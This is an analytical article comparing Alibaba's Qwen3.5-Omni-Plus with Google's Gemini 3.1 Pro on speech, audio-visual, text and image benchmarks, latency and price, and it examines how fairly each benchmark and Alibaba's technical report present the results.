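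Under the original rules, Whisper transcribes each spoken answer three times and GPT-4o mini marks each transcript from 1 to 10, with instructions not to favour long answers, since listeners can't skim them. Alibaba's figures are apparently these marks multiplied by ten, which puts Gemini at 7.6 and Plus at 7.5. The best model in the original study, GPT-4o-Audio, scored 6.3.

The 100 special recordings are the most interesting part of the test for comparing models that process audio directly, but they make up only 9% of it. Scoring two points higher on each would raise a model's average by just 0.18, or 1.8 on Alibaba's scale, which is still twice the gap between Gemini and Plus. One of the two could therefore be much better at recognizing stress and tone without it showing in the overall score.

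### Delay, interruptions and tone of voice

None of these benchmarks measures how quickly a model replies, which is often what makes a voice assistant pleasant or irritating to use. The Qwen team gives only theoretical figures for the delay before the first sound, in milliseconds:

| Simultaneous requests | Plus, audio input | Plus, video input | Flash, audio input | Flash, video input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
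| 1 | 435 | 651 | 235 | 426 |
| 4 | 619 | 1,515 | 298 | 891 |
| 8 | 955 | 1,980 | 352 | 1,625 |

With one request and audio input, Plus takes 435 milliseconds to produce its first playable sound. It spends 162 milliseconds producing the first piece of text and most of the remaining time generating enough text and speech for that sound. After that, Plus takes about 0.19 seconds to generate each second of speech, so it can easily stay ahead of playback.

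Real delays will be longer than these figures, which come from Alibaba's own optimised software and apparently leave out the time data spends travelling over the internet. Detecting whether a silent user has finished speaking or is just thinking also adds delay. With video input, handling eight requests at once triples Plus's delay to about two seconds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has no comparable figure. To hold a spoken conversation with it, a developer would have to wait for it to reason and generate text, then pass the text to a separate speech system. Plus is therefore likely to start speaking much sooner, though Alibaba didn't test this. A fairer comparison would be with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google's product for real-time conversation, which doesn't appear in Alibaba's results.

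The technical report also has no scores for two abilities that Alibaba claims for Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba says the model can tell whether a user who starts talking wants to interrupt it, which would stop it from falling silent whenever someone says "mm-hm". It also says users can tell the model to change the volume, speed or emotion of its speech.

The evaluation also barely covers long conversations. The Qwen team noticed that earlier versions of the model sometimes switched language, drifted out of character or followed instructions less well as a conversation went on. To reduce these problems, it added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. But it published no before-and-after results, and VoiceBench and WildSpeech-Bench consist of single questions.

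VoiceBench's main score also doesn't cover the mistakes people make when they talk. Chen and colleagues tested these separately with questions such as "What's the nocebo... I mean, the placebo phenomenon?" Such corrections lowered six older systems' scores by an average of 13%, and mispronounced words lowered them by 20%. Plus and Gemini are probably more robust, but the published scores don't show how much more.

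### Speech output

Alibaba judged speech output mainly by the word error rate (WER) of its transcripts. A low WER means the words are clear and complete, but the voice could still sound flat or stress the wrong word without raising the WER.

The first comparison used preset voices in 29 languages. Google's entry was Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS, a model for reading text aloud, so the results say nothing about Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. Plus had the lowest WER in more languages than any rival, but its average was no better than those of the Google and OpenAI systems:

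| System | Languages with the lowest WER | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 10 | 3.9% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 8 | 15.1% |
| MiniMax-Speech-2.8-HD | 5 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS | 4 | 3.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Audio | 2 | 3.9% |

ElevenLabs has a poor average because of error rates above 80% in Thai, Vietnamese and Hebrew, languages that its model probably doesn't support. It is still worth considering for Polish or Turkish, where it made the fewest errors.

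Against the Google model alone, Plus had a lower WER in 17 languages and a higher one in 12. The difference was less than half a percentage point in 13 of the 29. Plus had a much lower WER in Korean (1.3% against 4.1%) and Arabic (3.2% against 5.5%), while the Google model had a much lower one in Icelandic (6.3% against 10.3%), Danish (3.9% against 7.2%) and Hebrew (4.5% against 7.7%). For most major languages, the choice between them should depend on how the voices sound, which these tests don't measure.

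Alibaba overstates its results in voice cloning, in which a system imitates a voice from a short sample. The Qwen team says Plus had the lowest word error rate in 22 of 29 languages and outperformed the comparison systems. But Plus was compared with rival systems, MiniMax and ElevenLabs, in only 20 of the 29 languages, and it had the lowest error rate in 13 of those. In the other nine, it was compared only with the original human recordings.

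Beating a human recording is easier than it sounds because a clean synthetic voice avoids some causes of transcription errors, such as background noise and unclear speech. The recogniser, GPT-4o-Transcribe, made errors on 16.2% of the words in the Hebrew recordings and 17.8% in the Urdu ones, presumably because of these problems or its own weakness in those languages. The preset-voice test included commercial rivals in the same nine languages, and Plus had the lowest WER in only two, Tagalog and Persian. If the cloning test had included rivals, Plus would probably have won in far fewer than nine languages.

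The voice-similarity results are better evidence. Software compared each cloned voice with the original speaker's, and Plus had the closest match in 15 of the 20 languages in which rivals were also tested. The cloning tests included no Google system.

Plus also did well in two narrower cloning tests. On SEED, a common test in English and Chinese, it had the lowest WER of 13 systems in English (1.26%) but came third in Chinese (0.99%), behind CosyVoice 3 and MiniMax-Speech. When cloning a voice into a different language from the sample, it made the fewest errors in 11 of 12 language combinations (the Qwen team counted 10). Its three rivals in that test, Qwen3-Omni and two versions of CosyVoice, were also Alibaba models.

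## Does Qwen3.5-Omni match Gemini 3.1 Pro on video with sound?

On average, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus roughly matches Gemini 3.1 Pro on video with sound. It is better at describing short clips in detail and slightly better at answering spoken questions about what a camera is showing. Gemini is better at working out who is speaking and understanding long videos, and much better at searching the web to answer questions about a recording.

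Alibaba used eight audio-visual benchmarks, and Plus leads on three of them:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash | Plus | Plus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | 82.7 | 81.8 | 84.6 | +1.9 |
| WorldSense | 65.5 | 57.9 | 62.8 | −2.7 |
| AVUT | 85.6 | 81.4 | 85.0 | −0.6 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | 75.1 | 65.2 | 71.3 | −3.8 |
| VideoMME, with audio | 89.0 | 79.3 | 83.7 | −5.3 |
| Qualcomm IVD | 66.2 | 66.3 | 68.5 | +2.3 |
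| Omni-Cloze | 57.2 | 63.0 | 64.8 | +7.6 |
| OmniGAIA | 68.9 | 33.9 | 57.2 | −11.7 |

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* discusses these scores selectively. It describes Qwen's 2.3-point lead on Qualcomm IVD as "a substantial margin" but doesn't discuss WorldSense, AV-SpeakerBench or VideoMME, where Gemini leads by 2.7 to 5.3 points. It also presents Plus's 57.2% on OmniGAIA as an improvement in tool use without comparing it with Gemini's 68.9%.

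The benchmarks ask for quite different things:

| Benchmark | Task | Example (invented, except in the last two rows) |
|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | Connect sounds and events in everyday videos | What is on screen when the bell rings? |
| WorldSense | Recognise, understand and reason about many kinds of video | Why does the audience start laughing? |
| AVUT | Use information from the soundtrack | Which person on screen mentions the price? |
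| AV-SpeakerBench | Work out who speaks, what they say and when | How many people are visible when the woman says "thank you"? |
| VideoMME | Understand videos of up to an hour | What does the cook do just before opening the oven? |
| Qualcomm IVD | Answer a spoken question about a live scene | How many fingers am I holding up? |
| Omni-Cloze | Describe a clip in detail | What colour is the bowler's shirt? |
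| OmniGAIA | Search and use tools to answer a question about a recording | How old was this bridge when filming of *The Blues Brothers* began? |

### Is "match" the right word?

Gemini has the higher simple average over all eight benchmarks, 73.8 to Plus's 72.2. Alibaba's launch charts included only five of them (DailyOmni, WorldSense, AVUT, Qualcomm IVD and Omni-Cloze), and over those five Plus leads by 73.1 to 71.4.

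In each case, a single benchmark accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without Omni-Cloze, the launch-chart averages would be 75.0 for Gemini and 75.2 for Plus. Without OmniGAIA, the full-set averages would be 74.5 for Gemini and 74.4 for Plus.

Each of these two benchmarks is also connected to the model that leads on it. Qwen team members helped create Omni-Cloze, and OmniGAIA was built and checked using Gemini models. Without these two benchmarks, Gemini has a small lead, 77.4 to 76.0.

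Averaging such different tests is crude because random guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests but almost none on OmniGAIA. Points also tend to be harder to gain near the top of the scale. On VideoMME, Gemini leads by 5.3 points, and Plus gets about 48% more questions wrong (16.3% against 11.0%). Plus has a larger lead on Omni-Cloze, 7.6 points, but misses only 18% fewer details (35.2% against 42.8%).

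The models also differ more on individual benchmarks than on average. Plus's wins and losses largely cancel out, leaving an overall gap of 1.5 points, but the gap on individual benchmarks averages 4.5 points and is less than a point only on AVUT. For someone choosing a model for a particular job, the most similar benchmark is a better guide than the average.

### Detailed description: Omni-Cloze

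Omni-Cloze tests how many details a model includes when it describes a clip. In *Omni-Captioner*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 2,320 clips averaging 34 seconds from a public video collection and prepared a long description of each, with 30 blanks. The model under test describes the clip without seeing the blanks, and a second language model then tries to fill them in using only that description. Each blank has four possible answers and a "not given" option for details that the tested model's description leaves out.

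One clip shows a professional bowling match. The blanks include the colour of a player's shirt, which ear his earring is in, the ball's speed and what the crowd chants. Omni-Captioner, a small model that Ma and colleagues trained to write detailed descriptions, got the shirt and the earring right. It left out the ball's speed and gave one team's score as 136 instead of 146.

Plus's lead is much too large to be due to chance, since the standard error would be about one point even if each clip counted as only one question. But the lead may have as much to do with how the models write as with what they see and hear, because a missing detail lowers the score as much as a wrong one. In the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 43.6% of the blanks right and 5.2% wrong, and the other 51.1% were "not given", meaning it had left out the detail.

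Training can greatly change this habit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 16.6%, while Omni-Captioner, the same model after further training on long descriptions, scored 56.4%, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 57.2% in Alibaba's tests. A seven-billion-parameter model is unlikely to perceive video nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini probably detects many details that it leaves out of its descriptions. Prompting it for a longer description might narrow the gap considerably.

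However, longer descriptions can also contain more errors. Omni-Captioner got 10.4% of the blanks wrong, twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate. Ma and colleagues also found that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions became longer, they included more correct details and more invented ones. Alibaba published only the share of blanks that Plus got right, so we can't tell from Plus's lead whether its descriptions are more reliable.

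Omni-Cloze has close links to Alibaba. Five of its 12 authors list the Qwen Team as their affiliation, and seven of the 12 names also appear in the author list of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. The Qwen team may have trained Plus on descriptions from the same automated process that produced the benchmark's descriptions, and that would teach it which details to mention. However, the process used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among other models, to examine the clips, and human annotators corrected the results.

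Omni-Cloze is still a good measure of detail. Ma and colleagues showed people 500 pairs of descriptions by seven models and asked which in each pair was more detailed. The resulting ranking agreed closely with the Omni-Cloze scores (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Plus is therefore a sensible choice for a job such as making a video archive searchable, where omissions are a serious problem but a few errors are tolerable.

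### Everyday clips and spoken questions

Plus's other two wins are much smaller. DailyOmni (Zhou, Wang and Wu, 2025) has 1,197 multiple-choice questions about 684 videos, each 30 or 60 seconds long. Some ask what was happening on screen during a particular sound, and others involve ordering events, comparing parts of a video or making an inference. DeepSeek-V3, which can process only text, scored 35.6%, so the questions are hard to answer from their wording alone.

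Plus leads Gemini by 1.9 points on DailyOmni, or 23 questions. The standard error of that lead is about 1.1 points by the rule of thumb for two models on the same test, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Flash is also within a point of Gemini, which suggests that short everyday videos no longer separate these models well.

In Qualcomm IVD, the question is spoken in the recording, so the model has to understand the speech and connect it with the picture. Plus's accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points higher than Gemini's, and Flash matches Gemini.

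A likely reason for Plus's lead on Qualcomm IVD is that the Qwen team trained it to answer spoken questions as well as typed ones. The prompt could also matter, because a model that isn't told to answer the question in the soundtrack might describe the scene instead. Alibaba hasn't said what instructions it gave.

### Telling speakers apart: AV-SpeakerBench

AV-SpeakerBench is a stricter test of whether a model can combine sound and pictures. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025) created it in *See, Hear, and Understand* because models could answer many existing video questions from the pictures alone. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) explains that each question gives a cue in either the sound or the pictures and asks about the other at that moment. For example, a question might ask what someone says when a woman stands up. Neither a perfect transcript nor a perfect description of the silent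 video would be enough to answer it. Other questions ask how many people speak, or compare the pitch, loudness or speed of their speech.

Gemini's 3.8-point lead is probably real. Five of the benchmark's tasks contain 1,110 questions, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the full test is larger.

Alibaba has closed most of the gap in about half a year. Nguyen and colleagues divided their results into four groups, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 70.9% and 74.8% and Qwen3-Omni between 52.0% and 58.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has barely improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Plus scores at least 13 points higher than Qwen3-Omni did in any group.

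Nguyen and colleagues attributed Qwen3-Omni's deficit mainly to difficulty in combining sound and pictures, rather than to poor vision. The written timestamps that Alibaba added in Qwen3.5-Omni address this problem, so they may explain part of the improvement. But the Qwen team didn't compare results with and without them in its published work, and Plus also benefits from being a much larger model. Gemini remains the safer choice for tasks such as meeting minutes, where attributing a remark to the wrong person can matter more than mishearing a word.

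The models are practically tied on AVUT, which also depends heavily on the soundtrack, so Plus's weakness seems fairly specific to following several people.

### Longer videos: VideoMME and WorldSense

Plus does best against Gemini on short clips. It leads on DailyOmni and Omni-Cloze, whose clips last a minute or less. Gemini leads on WorldSense, whose clips last up to 11 minutes, and on VideoMME, whose clips last up to an hour.

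Part of the reason may be that Plus can take in only about 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second. VideoMME gives equal weight to three groups of videos: short (under two minutes), medium (four to 15 minutes) and long (30 to 60 minutes). All of the short videos fit within the limit, but none of the long ones do.

Plus can still process a longer video if it receives fewer or smaller frames. With a context of 256,000 tokens, 400 seconds of video leaves about 640 tokens for each second, of which only about six are for sound. An hour-long video leaves far fewer:

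256,000 tokens / 3,600 seconds ≈ 71 tokens per second

Subtracting the sound leaves about 65 tokens for the pictures, roughly a tenth of the previous amount. The model could see one 720p frame every ten seconds or one much smaller frame every second. Either would usually be enough to follow a lecture, but the model could miss a brief event at the slower rate or a line of small text in the smaller frames.

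Gemini has more room in its context. At low or medium resolution, which uses up to 70 tokens per frame, the frames from an hour of video at one frame per second take about 252,000 tokens, a quarter of its context. At high resolution, they would fill the whole context.

An earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that length matters. They had models describe the VideoMME videos, then had GPT-4o answer the questions from the descriptions:

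| Length of video | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Omni-Captioner | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 80.8 | 77.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 77.1 | 66.1 | 11.0 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 67.1 | 58.0 | 9.1 |

Omni-Captioner was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro on short videos but far behind on longer ones. This is only indirect evidence about Plus, which is newer and much larger. If Plus matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on short videos, the overall gap of 5.3 points would mean that Gemini led by about eight points on longer ones. Alibaba could settle the question by publishing Plus's scores for each video length.

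The limit can't be the whole explanation, because many WorldSense clips are short enough to fit within it. Gemini also reasons before it answers, which may help with questions that combine several moments in a video. On VideoMME, Plus scores only 1.8 points higher with the soundtrack than on the silent version, so hearing may matter less there than the name "with audio" suggests.

### Searching for answers: OmniGAIA

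*OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) requires much more than understanding a recording. Its 360 tasks are based on videos with sound or on pictures paired with audio. The videos last between 20 seconds and 39 minutes. A model can search the web, open pages and run code, and it must give a short answer in its own words.

In one task, a man visits the Joliet Iron Works, a historic site in Illinois. He sees a movable bridge in the distance and says that it reminds him of one in the film *The Blues Brothers*. The question asks for the name of the bridge he sees and how many years it had been standing when filming began. Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved it as follows:

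1. It worked out from the location that the bridge was probably the Ruby Street Bridge in Joliet.
2. It searched for the site and the bridge together, and found that the ironworks is just east of the Ruby Street Bridge.
3. It searched for the bridge's construction date and found 1935.
4. It searched for the start of filming and found July 1979.
5. It ran a line of code to calculate 1979 − 1935 = 44.

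The mention of the film is misleading because its best-known bridges are in Chicago. Qwen3-Omni chose Chicago's LaSalle Street Bridge, used 1928 as its construction date without searching, and answered 51 years. Li and colleagues then tested a version of Qwen3-Omni that they had trained to use tools. It looked up the LaSalle Street Bridge but never searched for a bridge in Joliet, so its answer of 94 years was calculated correctly but for the wrong bridge.

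These failures were typical. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni used tools ineffectively in 81% of its attempts and made reasoning errors in 80%, compared with 35% and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-Omni averaged one tool call per five tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than four per task.

Plus is far better at this than its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni. It solved 57.2% of the tasks in Alibaba's tests, while Qwen3-Omni solved 13.3% in the original study. The test settings differed, but that is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap. Plus would have ranked between Gemini 3 Flash (51.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (62.5%) in the original study.

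Gemini 3.1 Pro is still clearly better, solving 248 tasks (68.9%) to Plus's 206. The gap of 11.7 points is more than three times its standard error, even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Flash solved 122 tasks (33.9%) and trails Plus by far more here than on any of the other seven benchmarks, so the cheaper model is unlikely to do nearly as well for a customer who wants an assistant that can investigate what it sees and hears.

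Some of Gemini's lead over Plus may come from how the test was built. Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to extract information from the recordings, and Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 to screen the questions. Details that Gemini models tend to miss were therefore less likely to be tested. Three human reviewers checked every question against the recordings, which should have removed errors but couldn't add details that Gemini had overlooked.

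Alibaba's tests left out the original instruction to think step by step, which may also have lowered Plus's score. The Qwen team also doesn't say which search tool each model used, and a better search engine could noticeably improve results on tasks like the one about the bridge.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that OmniGAIA depends more on planning and searching than on seeing and hearing. Gemini 3 Flash solved 51.7% of the tasks when it received the recordings directly. When it could only ask a second copy of itself about the recordings, it still solved 46.4%, though it needed about twice as many tool calls. Plus's poor result on OmniGAIA is therefore only weak evidence against Alibaba's claim about audio-visual understanding. The result is much more relevant to Alibaba's other claim, that Qwen3.5-Omni can act as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools on its own.

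## How do they compare on text and images?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at hard reasoning in text and probably better at questions about images. It also costs several times as much to run and takes far longer to start answering.

For text, images and silent video, the Qwen team compared Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus only with another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, so the results don't show how it compares with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team's comparison tests whether adding audio made the model worse at these tasks, and adding audio made very little difference.

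### What did adding audio cost?

Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* describes Qwen3.5-Plus as a 397-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released on 16 February 2026. The version compared here is an instruct model, as is Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* calls Qwen3.5-Plus the "text-only counterpart" of Omni-Plus, although Qwen3.5-Plus also handles images and silent video. It is a sensible baseline because the two models belong to the same family and, according to the Qwen team, are the same size.

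These are the scores on text:

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Flash | Plus | Plus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 86.8 | 79.9 | 85.9 | −0.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | The same, with corrected questions from an older test | 94.3 | 90.0 | 94.2 | −0.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 67.4 | 54.9 | 66.4 | −1.0 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 92.3 | 86.0 | 92.0 | −0.3 |
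| IFEval | Following instructions | 89.7 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| IFBench | Following less familiar instructions | 51.1 | 38.4 | 52.6 | +1.5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across long documents | 62.0 | 46.0 | 57.0 | −5.0 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about long texts | 60.2 | 46.4 | 59.6 | −0.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 85.9 | 76.4 | 83.9 | −2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 67.1 | 56.6 | 65.6 | −1.5 |
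| HMMT Nov 25 | Competition mathematics | 86.2 | 59.0 | 84.4 | −1.8 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 68.3 | 51.5 | 65.5 | −2.8 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software tools | 66.1 | 55.3 | 63.3 | −2.8 |
| TAU2Bench | Customer service with tools | 82.7 | 78.0 | 81.0 | −1.7 |

Plus trails on 12 of the 14 tests and averages 1.4 points lower across all 14. Most of the gaps are too small to mean much individually. AA-LCR, for example, has only 100 questions, so even the five-point gap there is about one standard error. But if the two models were equally good, the chance of Plus losing at least 12 of the 13 tests that weren't ties would be less than 1 in 500. The Qwen team's claim of no "degradation" is therefore slightly too strong for text.

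The team also says that Plus follows instructions slightly better than the baseline, and attributes this to the model's later training stages. The evidence is weak, since the two models tied on IFEval and Plus led on IFBench by only four or five questions.

Two training choices probably helped Plus keep its other skills. The Qwen team started Plus from Qwen3.5's parameters and left the language model unchanged while first training the parts that process images and sound. Later, the team trained separate specialist models for text, vision and audio, then trained a single model to reproduce their answers.

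Flash is much weaker than Plus on text, scoring almost ten points lower on average and 25 points lower on HMMT. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of adding audio, because Flash is also much smaller than the baseline.

### Images and silent video

On images, adding audio seems to have cost nothing overall. Plus leads the baseline on eight of 24 tests, ties on one and trails on 15, but the average difference is close to zero. The table has some of those results and all six tests of silent video:

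| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Flash | Plus | Plus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 81.0 | 76.9 | 80.1 | −0.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU | 73.8 | 68.2 | 73.9 | +0.1 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 79.1 | 77.5 | 84.1 | +5.0 |
| CharXiv | Charts from scientific papers | 74.2 | 64.4 | 72.5 | −1.7 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long documents with images | 59.7 | 53.6 | 57.5 | −2.2 |
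| SLAKE | Medical images | 82.8 | 73.1 | 84.7 | +1.9 |
| VideoMME, silent | Videos of up to an hour | 81.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 | +0.9 |
| MLVU | Long videos | 85.1 | 81.9 | 86.8 | +1.7 |
| MVBench | Short clips | 76.7 | 70.8 | 79.0 | +2.3 |
| LVBench | Very long videos | 68.6 | 65.7 | 71.2 | +2.6 |
| MMVU | Expert-level videos | 67.1 | 62.7 | 67.5 | +0.4 |
| MME-VideoOCR | Text in videos | 74.2 | 70.5 | 77.0 | +2.8 |

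Plus's biggest gain over the baseline in either table is on RealWorldQA. The test has 765 questions, so a five-point lead is about 38 questions and unlikely to be luck. Audio seems an unlikely cause, and Plus scored slightly lower than the baseline on the other three general image tests. A change in the training images or in how Plus words its answers seems more likely.

Plus is weakest on documents. It scored lower on four of the five tests that involve reading text, charts or diagrams in images, with the largest gap on long documents. AA-LCR also involves long documents, so the two results may reflect the same small weakness, but Plus was almost level on LongBench v2.

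The gains on silent video are more consistent, averaging 1.8 points. The Qwen team suggests that training on pictures and sound together improved the model's understanding of the pictures. This is plausible because a soundtrack often describes or explains what is on screen. But Plus also had more training on video, which could have raised its scores even without sound. To separate the two effects, the team would have to train another copy of the model on the same videos with the sound removed.

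### How far ahead is Gemini?

The technical report describes Plus's performance on text and images as "state-of-the-art", but it gives no Gemini scores for either. Google DeepMind published its own results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two of the tests match Alibaba's closely enough to compare:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested by Google | Plus, tested by Alibaba | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 94.3 | 83.9 | 10.4 |
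| MMMU-Pro | 80.5 | 73.9 | 6.6 |

Gemini reasoned at its high thinking level before answering, while Plus answered directly. Google specifies the "Diamond" set of GPQA, its 198 hardest questions. Alibaba writes only "GPQA" but most likely used the same set, as most developers do. Gemini got about 6% of the questions wrong and Plus about 16%.

The MMMU-Pro gap is less certain. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2% on its *MMMU Pro leaderboard*, nearly eight points above Google's own figure. The difference between those two scores is larger than Gemini's lead over Plus. Gemini is probably still ahead, since the higher score would widen the gap, but there is no result for Plus under the same conditions.

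Both companies also used τ²-bench, the customer service test that Alibaba calls TAU2Bench. Google gives separate scores for retail (90.8%) and telecoms (99.3%), while Alibaba gives only one overall score, so those results aren't comparable.

Artificial Analysis tested both models itself in early 2026. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* (2026) and Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* (2026) reproduced its April scores for Plus, which can be set beside its scores for Google's model:

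| Test | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.1 | 82.6 | 11.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 44.7 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| SciCode | Programming for science | 58.9 | 40.5 | 18.4 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across long documents | 72.7 | 52.7 | 20.0 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 77.1 | 51.2 | 25.9 |
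| Terminal-Bench Hard | Tasks on a computer's command line | 53.8 | 21.2 | 32.6 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service with tools | 95.6 | 88.3 | 7.3 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | Average of ten benchmarks | 57.2 | 38.6 | 18.6 |

Gemini's lead is largest on the hardest questions and on long practical tasks, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. It is smallest on telecom customer service, where both models score close to the maximum.

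These results also support the developers' published scores. Alibaba's scores for Plus were only 1.3 points higher than Artificial Analysis's on GPQA and 1.4 points higher on IFBench, and Google's GPQA score for Gemini was almost identical. The biggest difference was on AA-LCR, where Alibaba reported 57.0% and Artificial Analysis measured 52.7%, a gap of only about four questions in 100. Alibaba's text scores for Plus therefore seem reliable, even though Alibaba left out the rival that would have scored higher.

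The two models had different limits on answer length. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the same prompts and scoring rules for every model, but limits models without reasoning to 16,384 tokens per answer. Reasoning models can write as much as their developers allow, which is about 65,000 tokens for Gemini. The lower limit could reduce Plus's score by a few points on very long problems.

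Thinking probably accounts for only part of the gap. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at 45, apparently with reasoning turned on. If Plus could match that score by reasoning in the same way, it would gain about six points and still trail Gemini by 12. Plus also reasons to some extent within its answers. It wrote 16 million tokens during the index tests, four times the median for similar models without reasoning, and it could hardly score 84.4% on competition mathematics without writing out its working.

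### Why did both scores later fall?

By autumn 2026, the index scores were much lower than in April. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* listed Plus at 20, while Google's model had 30. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests with harder ones, and in September it removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. The autumn scores come from version 4.2 or later of the index, so they can't be compared with the April scores.

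Plus scored 20, above the median of 17 for models without reasoning in a similar price range. Gemini's comparison group also includes reasoning models and has a median of 28, so Plus's above-median score doesn't mean it is close to Gemini.

The score of 20 is also an estimate. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of AI models, explains that Artificial Analysis may publish an estimate while a full evaluation is pending. Plus scores about two thirds as high as Gemini in both versions of the index, but the autumn result adds little evidence if the estimate relies on the earlier tests.

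### Price and speed

Plus is much cheaper. These are Artificial Analysis's figures from autumn 2026:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Price per million output tokens | $12.00 | $4.80 |
| Delay before the first token | 26.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 136 | 123 |

The final bills can differ by more than the prices do, because customers also pay for the tokens Gemini writes while thinking. In the version 4.0 tests, Gemini used about 57 million output tokens and Plus used 16 million. At these prices, the output would cost about $684 for Gemini and $77 for Plus, a ninth as much.

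Plus loses some of this advantage when a customer sends the same material repeatedly. Google charges $0.20 per million tokens for input already stored on its servers. Artificial Analysis's average price for Plus, $0.84 per million tokens, implies no such discount, so repeated input would still cost $0.40. Someone who asks dozens of questions about one long report might pay less for the input with Gemini.

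Once they start writing, the two models are about equally fast. A 500-token answer would take Plus about six seconds in total and Gemini about 30, with nearly all of Gemini's time spent thinking. These speeds vary with demand. In another set of measurements, Gemini took 14.8 seconds to start answering and Plus took 2.9. In April, Plus wrote only about 50 tokens per second.

### Which is better for audio and hard reasoning?

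Gemini is the better choice for difficult questions about a recording that both models can understand well, such as checking the argument in an English-language physics lecture. Its lead in scientific reasoning is much larger than any difference in how accurately the two models transcribe clear English. Gemini also scored higher on MMAR and OmniGAIA, which combine audio with several steps of reasoning or research.

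Plus makes more sense when speech is hard to recognize, as with Chinese dialects, because good reasoning can't reliably correct a poor transcript. It is also more practical for live conversation, where few people would wait 15 to 26 seconds for a reply, and for sorting thousands of recordings at low cost.

A third option is to have Plus transcribe or describe the recording and another model reason about the text. This adds a step, and the second model gets no information about any tone of voice or background noise that Plus leaves out. But the second model doesn't need to process audio, so it doesn't have to be Gemini. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) vs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, OpenAI's model scored 39 on the Intelligence Index to Gemini's 30 and cost $0.50 per task to Gemini's $0.67.

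## What have later tests found?

Later tests found Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro close overall, but with different strengths. Gemini is better at following what people say in long recordings and at recognising when nobody is talking to it. It also beat a Qwen3.5-Omni model at keeping track of a conversation. Plus is better at noticing sounds other than speech. It also transcribes Chinese more accurately, though its lead was smaller on a rival company's recordings than in Alibaba's tests.

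Five studies published between May and November 2026 compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba researchers wrote or co-wrote four of them, so most of this evidence isn't fully independent. The fifth comes from iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company with a competing model. Alibaba also retested Plus in September, but without Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Long recordings

The closest result comes from questions about long recordings. *MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,769 recordings in 16 languages, with a median length of 37 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 5,038 questions about them, and a language expert checked every question against the audio. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked each answer right or wrong. Human markers agreed with it on 114 of 117 sampled answers. Both models ran at their default settings, so Gemini presumably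 used its high thinking level.

Gemini scored 61.3% and Plus 60.9%, a gap of only 20 questions. But 3,840 of the questions are about what people say, and the other 1,198 are about sounds such as laughter, applause and music. The two models did very differently on them:

| Task | Speech: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Speech: Plus | Other sounds: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Other sounds: Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 89.8 | 84.3 | 17.1 | 35.2 |
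| Reasoning | 70.2 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 63.9 |
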